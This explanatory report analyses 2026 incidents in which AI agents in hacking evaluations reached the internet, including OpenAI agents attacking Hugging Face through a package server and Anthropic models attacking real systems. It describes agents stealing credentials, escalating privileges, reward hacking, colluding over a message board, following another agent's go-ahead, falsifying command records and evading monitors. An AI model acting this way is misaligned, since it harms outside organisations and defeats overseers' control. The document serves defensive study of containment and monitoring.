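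Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos 5, often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did better, but possibly in part because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

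Some of Mythos 5's reasoning was bad. It often took the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for the maintainer being simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested.

### Faulty tests and faulty models

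Models from two more developers were accidentally given internet access. OpenAI reports that one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website during Irregular's tests, after a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. The site's address matched the fictional target's name. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

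| Case | How the agents reached the internet | Isolation around the agents | What they gained from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Misconfiguration | Not broken | Data and credentials, and in one case an administrator's rights |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | Misconfiguration | Not broken | Use of a website's own credentials |
| Meta model | Testing error | Not broken | Exploited a flaw at another company |
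| AISI's tests | Deliberate access | Not broken | Use of another agent's token, while the attack on the open-source project failed |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Exploited a package server | Broken | System-level access |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped these different failures together. In his view, their common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes Anthropic's incidents to a problem with outside test providers rather than four separate model failures.

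That explanation fits Anthropic's four incidents fairly well, since they all happened on one partner's tests. It fits AISI's less well, because the tester was different, the access was deliberate and the prompt named the networks in scope, yet Mythos 5 still targeted third parties. AISI (2026) treats the two problems separately. It says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and that the models' behaviour still needs investigating because people increasingly leave agents to work unsupervised.

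Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to calling any of this AI "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She is right that people chose the task, the tools and the missing safeguards. But every agent in AISI's test had instructions to hack, and AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, puts more weight on the routes the agents chose. He points out that developers have a strong commercial interest in stopping this behaviour but have not yet managed to.

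## Misbehaving inside a task and breaking out: what separates them

Mythos 5 broke through no barrier when it pressed a stranger to accept malicious code, while OpenAI's agents broke through several on their way to Hugging Face. Headlines called both "rogue". The security terms describe the access an agent gains, but an account of misbehaviour also has to cover whether anyone wanted the action done. For each action, it helps to ask whether somebody with the right to decide authorised it and whether the system permitted it. The system permitted an action if it would have carried it out before the agent exploited a flaw, tricked another program or picked up someone else's credential.

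The answers combine in four ways. The grid is an analysis of the published cases, not a standard that the companies apply.

| | The system permits it | The system blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Ordinary work | Authorised but blocked |
| **Not authorised** | Out-of-scope action | Escalation or escape, if the agent gets through |

On Ana's server, running the tests is ordinary work, browsing customer records is out of scope, and exploiting a kernel flaw to become root is escalation. Reading the sample data was authorised but blocked, because Ana forgot to give the agent access to the test database.

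An agent may be able to take an action because somebody granted it too much access, or because a control that everyone assumed was there is missing. The gym's waitlist was the second case. In terms of customers' rights, the cancellation was horizontal escalation, but the agent met no barrier, so it counts as an out-of-scope action on this grid. Either label is defensible if whoever uses it also mentions the missing check.

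Permission from another agent does not count as authorisation. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, after reasoning that this would be unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as permission and carried on.

### When the task is authorised but the way is blocked

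An agent may be permitted to pursue a goal without being permitted to use every means of reaching it. An agent that hits a block should look for another permitted route or report the problem, and OpenAI's agents often did neither. On 13 May, the day after an agent left a note asking for a missing protein file, another agent in the same training experiment needed that file. The experiment had internet access, so the agent's searches of public sources were ordinary work. When they failed, it went to Hugging Face and, according to OpenAI, continued the search with someone else's privileges by using an access token that a user there had exposed.

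The obstacle can be the task itself rather than an access rule. Each task in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, names a flaw that the agent must use, and some of those flaws cannot produce the required result. The agent that started the main message board in July had concluded that its assigned flaw could not reveal the flag, and it used its first message to ask for ideas.

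OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would give the agent a legitimate way to end a task it cannot complete, which ExploitGym did not offer.

### Cases that test the distinction

Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. It can happen with or without unauthorised access. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in training was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The company points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find such shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw. If Ana's agent has permission to change the tests and rewrites a failing one so that it passes, the agent is cheating by an out-of-scope action.

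Other cheating requires an agent to escalate its privileges, which it can do without leaving its sandbox. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was kept, obtained the program, copied it into its answer and received a reward. The agent never left the environment OpenAI had set up for the task, but it still broke through a barrier, because the designers had deliberately hidden the library.

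By contrast, the agents that left out-of-scope notes on the package server communicated across sandboxes without breaking anything. Greenblatt reports that the July message board required only the permissions agents needed to install packages. In tasks where OpenAI provides a collaboration tool, asking another agent for help is ordinary work, and the company believes that training with this tool encouraged agents to improvise their own channels. A note asking for a missing file is a mild breach, but the misbehavior became much more serious when the same channel later carried stolen credentials and working attacks.

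Anthropic told its agents in a prompt that they had no path to the internet, but one was open. Anthropic had not forbidden anything, so on this grid connecting to the internet was out of scope at most, while the break-ins were escalation. One run can therefore contain ordinary work, out-of-scope actions and escalation, so it is better to classify each action than to give the whole run, or the model, a single label.

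In SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark for container escapes, testers ask the agent to break out of its container. The container is meant to block the escape, but the testers have authorised it, so an agent that succeeds has exposed a weakness without misbehaving. Such requests may become common, since OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own agents to attack the protections of their live systems. But the permission needs a limit. SandboxEscapeBench puts a virtual machine around each container, and ExploitGym's instructions allowed an attack on only one program through one flaw. An agent that goes past such a limit is no longer carrying out the test.

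### How a setting changes the label

An agent that fetches a page from the internet can fall into three of the four categories, depending on how its network is configured. In AISI's tests, the agent was doing ordinary work, because the testers had deliberately provided internet access. In Anthropic's tests, it took an out-of-scope action, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In OpenAI's tests, it escaped, because the network controls blocked direct connections and the agents had to trick the package server into making them. The incidents cannot show whether Anthropic's models would have tried, failed and given up or looked for a way around the block if their connection had been closed.

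Whether an agent misbehaved inside its task or broke out of it is a poor guide to its motive. Exploiting an unknown flaw to break out is good evidence that the agent will force its way past barriers that block its task, because an agent that respects barriers would have stopped. Using an open path is little evidence of this, since an agent that respects barriers may use it just as readily. Breaking out is much weaker evidence of malice, because an agent that only wants a missing file may exploit the same flaw as one that wants to cause damage.

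A failed attempt is about as informative about a model as a successful one. The forged request that failed on 8 May suggests much the same about the models as the one that reached the internet on 26 May, although the consequences were very different. Mythos 5.1's results in Anthropic's simulated tests showed that an absence of escapes does not prove good behaviour either.

Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but it can also mislead. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outsider would see its answer. The model's internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements overstated its confidence or didn't match its internal state. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat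 the internet as simulated.

### How reward hacking links the categories

The strongest evidence that a single habit connects these categories comes from ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), but OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700).

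This supports the idea that agents turned to unauthorised help when they could not do the task properly. It does not show that impossible tasks alone caused the behaviour, because difficult tasks also keep agents running longer, with more time to find the board. The unsolved tasks may also not be the same as the impossible ones. Greenblatt estimates that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If that holds for the tasks as well, at least 269 are impossible, and models had already produced accepted answers for about 70 of them. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from cheating that nobody noticed.

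OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part in the message board. It had given some agents far more than its public products allow, to measure their full ability. The company says its models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they continued. But agents that work longer also have more chances to come across the board by accident, so the trend alone doesn't show that they grew more reckless.

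The data from training helps with this because it covers the period before the evaluation. OpenAI improved the monitors that read its models' reasoning so that they better detected this kind of behaviour, then used them to review past runs. During one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some of the probing earned rewards, as in the case of the browser running as root. This is fairly good evidence that training strengthened the habit, though a controlled comparison with and without rewards for such behaviour would be better.

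Agents seeking higher scores acted in every part of the grid. They began with authorised tasks that they could not complete, left notes that nobody had approved, and then exploited the package server and Hugging Face. None of this improved their scores. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have submitted it. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents kept attacking real systems for days to get around the one they expected.

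### What the agents understood and wanted

Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the incident with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved used OpenAI's unreleased model, and most of the others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

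The agents were told to use only the assigned flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". The investigators found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the models usually wrote that the real systems were part of the exercise.

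To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of them from the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
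| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60% of cases, the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, and in about 30% they mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, and the categories overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. Even so, early accounts that described the attack as the theft of an answer key left out the most common motive.

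Some agents also sacrificed their own chances of success to help the group. They ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little budget left and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. One agent gave up a very large budget after reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may explain this behavior, but the investigators were not asked to examine training.

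Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. Of the few that held back, one inferred that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay out entirely. OpenAI quotes others that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined. Some agents set odd limits. One refused to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. The agent that first got files out of a Hugging Face worker later vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner through a hijacked account, objecting that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

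No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. These agents reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. So an agent that declined to join left the attack with one fewer participant but did nothing else to stop it.

The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had contact with the board,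 so they do little to explain why most agents never took part.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Greenblatt and the METR researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

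There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this. Findings based on direct quotations or the record of the board are therefore more reliable than the percentages for motives.

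### Containment failure or alignment failure

People who accept these facts still disagree about what went wrong. Some think containment failed in a way that established security practice would have prevented. Others think the models were misaligned, meaning that the models' aims differed from their developers', and that the weak containment only exposed this.

In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He starts from the premise that the methods were familiar, since the agents exploited flaws, stole credentials and used them to move between systems, as human intruders do. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward agrees that the agents invented no wholly new method, although he was struck by their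 persistence and how they combined several weaknesses. OpenAI puts more weight on the number of agents that worked at once and shared discoveries. That changes how quickly defenders have to respond, but McKerchar's premise that the methods were familiar still largely holds.

He then argues that established controls work against such methods whoever uses them. He recommends blocking whole techniques instead of individual flaws, treating credentials as a main line of control, and leaving as few routes as possible between a sensitive environment and the internet. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap its tests. Keirstead, a security expert, told the technology news site The Stack that agents should have had to ask outside operators to place packages in a read-only location. He added that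 high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction.

The record strongly supports this part of the case. Without the package server's outside connection, the agents would have lost their main route to the internet, and a read-only store would have stopped them from leaving notes in it. OpenAI's tools raised alerts in June and early July, so Keirstead went too far in suggesting that nobody monitored the environment. But the staff who responded to the alerts did not grasp how serious the activity was.

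In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar also blames basic engineering more than alignment, and adds that an agent should never be able to alter the record of its own actions. The two main reports appear to conflict on whether agents managed to do this. Greenblatt found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made a command appear to do something other than what it did, mostly in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both can be true if the investigators received a different record from the one the monitors read. Haldar's rule is sensible either way, because a false record would make any later investigation unreliable.

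A weaker argument on this side is that the model simply followed instructions. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The later evidence favours Hobbhahn, because the instructions restricted the method and the agents recognised they were breaking that restriction. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI was careless with unpredictable systems, and that it makes no sense to attribute malicious intent to a language model. He may be right about the carelessness, but the case for an alignment failure requires only that the models kept pursuing a score by means they had identified as unauthorised, not that they were malicious.

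McKerchar also expected AI attackers to remain easy to detect, partly because nothing in a training process based on coding tasks "rewards not getting caught". The investigation gives some reason to doubt this. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. If a model expects a checker to decide its reward, concealment can help it earn that reward. The agents rarely tried to hide from people, but the techniques that fool an automated checker may also fool a person reading the same log.

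Cotra makes the main argument for alignment in Axios. She calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will search as hard as they can for holes. Agents were using the rebuilt package server to reach the internet about two days after OpenAI had repaired it, which is some evidence for her view. McKerchar can answer that OpenAI rebuilt a server with an outside connection, and that agents can't find a flaw in a connection that doesn't exist. This is a very good reply for a sealed test environment.

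Containment works less well for agents that need access to do their jobs. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of trying something harmful and a probability q of succeeding if it tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. With 20,000 agents and a pq of one in 10,000, figures chosen only for illustration, this is about 86%. Dividing either p or q by 100 reduces it to about 2%. Better alignment lowers p, and better containment lowers q. But nothing blocks an out-of-scope action, so q is close to 1 and the chance of harm depends almost entirely on p.

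OpenAI's follow-up experiment shows how hard it is to classify a remedy as either engineering or alignment. OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks again, this time with the software and standing instructions that it uses for ChatGPT. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Haldar would count these additions as better harness engineering, while OpenAI describes them as a way to reduce misalignment. The result suggests that OpenAI could have made the behaviour much rarer without building a stronger sandbox. But the experiment was preliminary, OpenAI ran it itself after the incident, and a model that behaves well under one set of instructions may still behave badly under another.

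The choice of diagnosis also affects how people judge the company. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that OpenAI's first statement, in July, described extraordinarily capable models rather than negligence or a badly configured sandbox, so the apology also served as an advertisement. The technology newsletter Platformer considered a similar suspicion but doubted that any promotional benefit could outweigh the damage of having a model that OpenAI could not control. Lawfare's criticism fits the July statement better than the August reports, in which OpenAI admits that it left out safeguards and failed to act on early warnings.

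Neither side's leading advocates reject the other's remedy. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar applies the containment argument to Anthropic's incidents but accepts that instructions and trained restraint are worth having as extra protection. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented those incidents but still classifies the models' conduct as misaligned. The practical reason to start with containment is that engineers can check whether a connection is closed, whereas Anthropic's tests before release did not detect misalignment this severe. Cotra responds that companies also need shared, uniformly enforced minimum standards so that they stop producing models with a motive to cheat.

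## Defence in depth: layers that do not fail together

Stronger containment and better-behaved models can each catch some of what the other misses, so developers have good reason to use both. Defence in depth means using several independent protections so that one failure does not expose everything. Whether the protections fail independently matters more than how many there are. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends defence in depth because an agent combines AI with ordinary software, and a failure in either could compromise the whole system.

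### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an agent has to get past three layers, and each stops 99% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%.

Now suppose the three layers share a component, such as a server that stores the administrator's password for all of them, and one attempt in 1,000 takes control of it. The chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts becomes 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%.

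Suppose a shared weakness opens all n layers with probability c, and otherwise each layer independently lets through a share p of attempts. An attempt then succeeds with probability c + (1 − c)pⁿ. Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the probability never falls below c.

| Arrangement | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 100 | virtually 100% |
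| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Three independent layers | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Three layers, shared weakness of 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| Ten layers, shared weakness of 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| Three layers, shared weakness of 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | 2% |

Artifactory, the package server in the Hugging Face incident, was a shared component of this kind, because agents used it both to pass messages between containers and to reach the internet.

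In the table, every attempt starts from nothing, but OpenAI's agents built on each other's work. On 19 July, some of them gained administrator access with a key that other agents had stolen six days earlier. Suppose one attempt in 100 finds a hole in a given layer, and the hole then stays open to every agent. The agents then need about 300 attempts to get through three layers instead of a million, because the 100 attempts needed for each layer are added together rather than multiplied.

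OpenAI argues that, against independent controls, a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls", but this is too optimistic if the agents can save their progress. Fast repairs restore much of the benefit of layering. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and engineers close each hole within ten attempts, the agents have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting past the next layer in time. These figures are illustrative, since real failure rates change as agents learn and engineers alter the system.

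### What each layer catches

On Ana's server, the main layers would work like this:

| Layer | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent changing customer records with the billing program's password | Software flaws, and passwords that strangers have left exposed |
| Process isolation, by a container or virtual machine | The agent reading Ben's payroll files | Data sent over a permitted connection |
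| Egress control | The agent sending customer records to an outside address | Damage inside the server, and requests that a permitted service relays |
| Hardened supporting services | The agent using the company's package server to reach the internet | Flaws in those services that nobody has found |
| Monitoring | Repeated attempts going unnoticed | Harmful activity that looks ordinary |
| Shutdown | Further steps after an alert | Harm already done |
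| The model's own restraint | Misuse of access that the agent legitimately holds | Cases that the model misjudges |

Some of these protections can fail together. The same kernel enforces file permissions and container isolation, so one kernel flaw can defeat both barriers between the agent and Ben's files. Monitoring depends on shutdown, because an alert achieves little if nobody can stop the agent. It also depends on narrow credentials, since agents that read the monitoring tool's credentials, as OpenAI's did, may be able to interfere with it.

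To find such dependencies, an engineer can take any two layers and ask which single failure would defeat both.

### Testing a virtual machine and an egress filter

In July 2026, Red Hat, which sells software for running containers inside small virtual machines, tested two layers, a virtual machine and an egress filter, separately and together. The filter allowed connections only to the server running the model. All three configurations ran the same coding agent with the same model.

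The first attack sent the agent's settings, which can include passwords and keys, to a machine standing in for an attacker's. Red Hat ran the sending command directly, rather than relying on a planted instruction to persuade the model, to test what would happen if the model's judgement failed. The second attack used a publicly known kernel flaw that lets a program in one container alter data that other containers use. Red Hat then checked a new container on the same machine for the altered data.

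| Configuration | Sending secrets out | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | Secrets leaked | Contained |
| Egress filter only | Blocked | Another container affected |
| Both | Blocked | Contained |

The results are a good argument for using both layers, but they come from a vendor that chose one attack to suit each layer. Combining the layers covered more kinds of attack but provided no backup, because each attack faced only one layer that could stop it. If the filter had failed, the virtual machine would have let the secrets out.

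Red Hat warns that a kernel flaw could also corrupt any security tool that shares a kernel with the agent. In the combined configuration, the filter ran inside the virtual machine alongside the agent, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel might disable the filter and let the agent send data out without escaping the virtual machine. A second filter outside the virtual machine would not depend on that kernel.

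### Limits that the agent cannot change

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, and the same requirement applies to every layer. Suppose the firewall on Ana's server blocks the internet, but her agent is allowed to edit the firewall's rules. The agent effectively has internet access, because it can grant itself that access. In the earlier notation, if E includes the right to change E, the agent's real reach is everything it could add.

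The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance applies this idea beyond permissions. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself. The guidance also restricts delegation to other agents, since an agent that cannot raise its own privileges might otherwise start another agent with more. It calls for an expiry time on each delegation and a record of who granted what.

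OpenAI now plans to block workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits or opening new routes out. Including services is sensible because an agent that takes over a service can also use that service's rights.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI designed its new research environment assuming that agents may take over a workload, a service or a whole machine. High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run inside a virtual machine. Two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and the other in the cluster's infrastructure, limit where that code can connect.

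High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. If one needs web material for a specific purpose, it can use a controlled service that stores copies of pages. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service, but only case by case. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out.

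This addresses the weakness that the agents exploited in July. An agent that defeats the network controls around its sandbox should still face the cluster's controls, even if it has root on the virtual machine. But both sets of controls would fail together if one stolen administrator credential could change both, so their independence depends on how OpenAI protects those credentials.

OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that should raise an alert if an agent touches them, and automatic checks that the controls still work. It plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly. Testing has to be repeated because several unrelated changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap in the defences.

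OpenAI wants monitors to read the reasoning and actions of every model that has tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this rule, staff who had traced suspicious activity to an evaluation advised that it did not have to stop.

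If notifying staff takes thirty minutes and deciding what to do takes another thirty, agents could still do a lot of damage. In June, agents needed only 22 minutes to set up two administrator accounts. But the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted days, so even a one-hour response could have prevented most of it. OpenAI is also building a system to stop evaluations automatically when staff do not answer an alert.

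OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company makes this claim in hindsight, having improved the monitors after studying the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

### Anthropic's changes

On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that its cybersecurity evaluations had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. They had also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a process for checking that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. Anthropic had been strengthening its security more broadly since April, for instance by making its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, but that work had left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

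Anthropic's main addition is a classifier model that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so monitoring and shutdown work even when no one is awake. Anthropic also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes, and it has unreleased models try to escape them so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find.

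Anthropic then searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system.

Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to the following practices. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment. Evaluators should check this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task has a legitimate solution. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes beyond it.

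Prompts should state the agent's scope, and state it as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network and gives the agent access. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access", that statement becomes false, and the model may conclude that the internet it sees is fake.

There is independent evidence that stating the scope matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a benchmark that measured how often coding agents take harmless but unrequested actions. Removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. Such a sentence is easy to include, but Mythos 5's behaviour in replays suggests that the sentence's effect can fade within a few turns.

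### Harnesses, monitors and the model's restraint

In OpenAI's follow-up experiment, its production harness and instructions made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer in some comparisons. The baseline was the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI's report attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another. It says only that the rate "can" fall this far, so a hundredfold reduction may not be typical.

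Even a reduction of that size may not be enough when agents share discoveries, because one agent can give a working method to all the others. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would still have taken part.

OpenAI also tested Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. In each run from the incident that OpenAI examined, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

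Anthropic ran similar tests on three of its four incidents. The table shows how much of each model's activity three existing protections would have flagged or blocked:

| Protection | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block hacking in released models | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which checks commands before they run | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
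| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | about 1% of actions | about 50% of actions | caught only because the model described the harm |

The filters were the strongest of the three, because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. Auto mode would probably have prevented the harm in two incidents but not in the third. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic did not test enough replays to show how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

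When Anthropic gave the transcript monitor only Mythos 5's actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, the share it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But in the research model's incident, the monitor caught only what the model had written about the harm, so removing the reasoning is not a complete solution. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would have caught all three incidents.

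Auto mode and the transcript monitor were weak on different incidents, and defence in depth depends on this kind of independence. Three incidents are too few to show that the pattern would hold, and a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards cannot prevent the harm it finds. Anthropic says its new blocking classifier reliably catches all these behaviours, but it built the classifier after learning of the incidents.

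The model's own restraint is a layer that developers shape through training. To test how flawed training affects it, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. It then ran this version and eight other models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The specially trained version attacked in 38% of runs, and the other eight models never did.

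This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model more willing to attack. The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because Mythos 5, one of those eight models, still did something severely harmful in most of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, so developers should not rely on a model's restraint alone.

### Official guidance

On 1 May, before the summer's incidents, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with the Australian Signals Directorate and other allied agencies. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Practice has moved the other way. Anthropic, for example, routinely gives Claude wide access.

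The guidance recommends granting only the permissions each task requires, using temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and checking identity and authorisation afresh on every request. This check is part of zero trust, a design in which a system does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. The agencies refer readers to *Zero Trust Architecture*, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers computer systems in general.

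The agencies want a central service to decide whether to allow each request. This makes rules easier to apply consistently, but many systems then depend on the same service, and an agent that controlled it could gain access to many of them at once. The sandbox and the network controls should therefore keep restricting the agent even when the central service wrongly approves a request.

The guidance also suggests having agents check each other's work, but two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, and at Hugging Face one agent went ahead with an attack because another had told it to. The guidance is more convincing when it recommends using several independent monitoring systems and comparing what agents report with the system's own logs.

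After the incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent's software. It recommends separating, where possible, the place where the agent runs, the services that support it, and the system that runs the model. It also recommends making named people responsible for each agent's operation.

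The NCSC says organisations must be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connections to the network and the model. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, even if the organisation has lost control of the machine it runs on. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, so responders may need to cut off the network as well.

### What the layers cost

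Security work takes people and time away from other projects. In the effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents, it also paused higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks. Isolation can slow agents down too. Rashidi's survey includes one system that added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its designers tested, which implies that the overhead was higher on some queries.

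False alarms accumulate as developers add layers. If each of three layers independently blocks 1% of harmless actions, a task with 100 actions has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finishing without an interruption. Independent layers are less likely to all miss a harmful action, but they also give harmless actions more separate chances to be blocked. Developers therefore need layers with very low false-alarm rates. Otherwise, users will start approving everything or switch the protections off.

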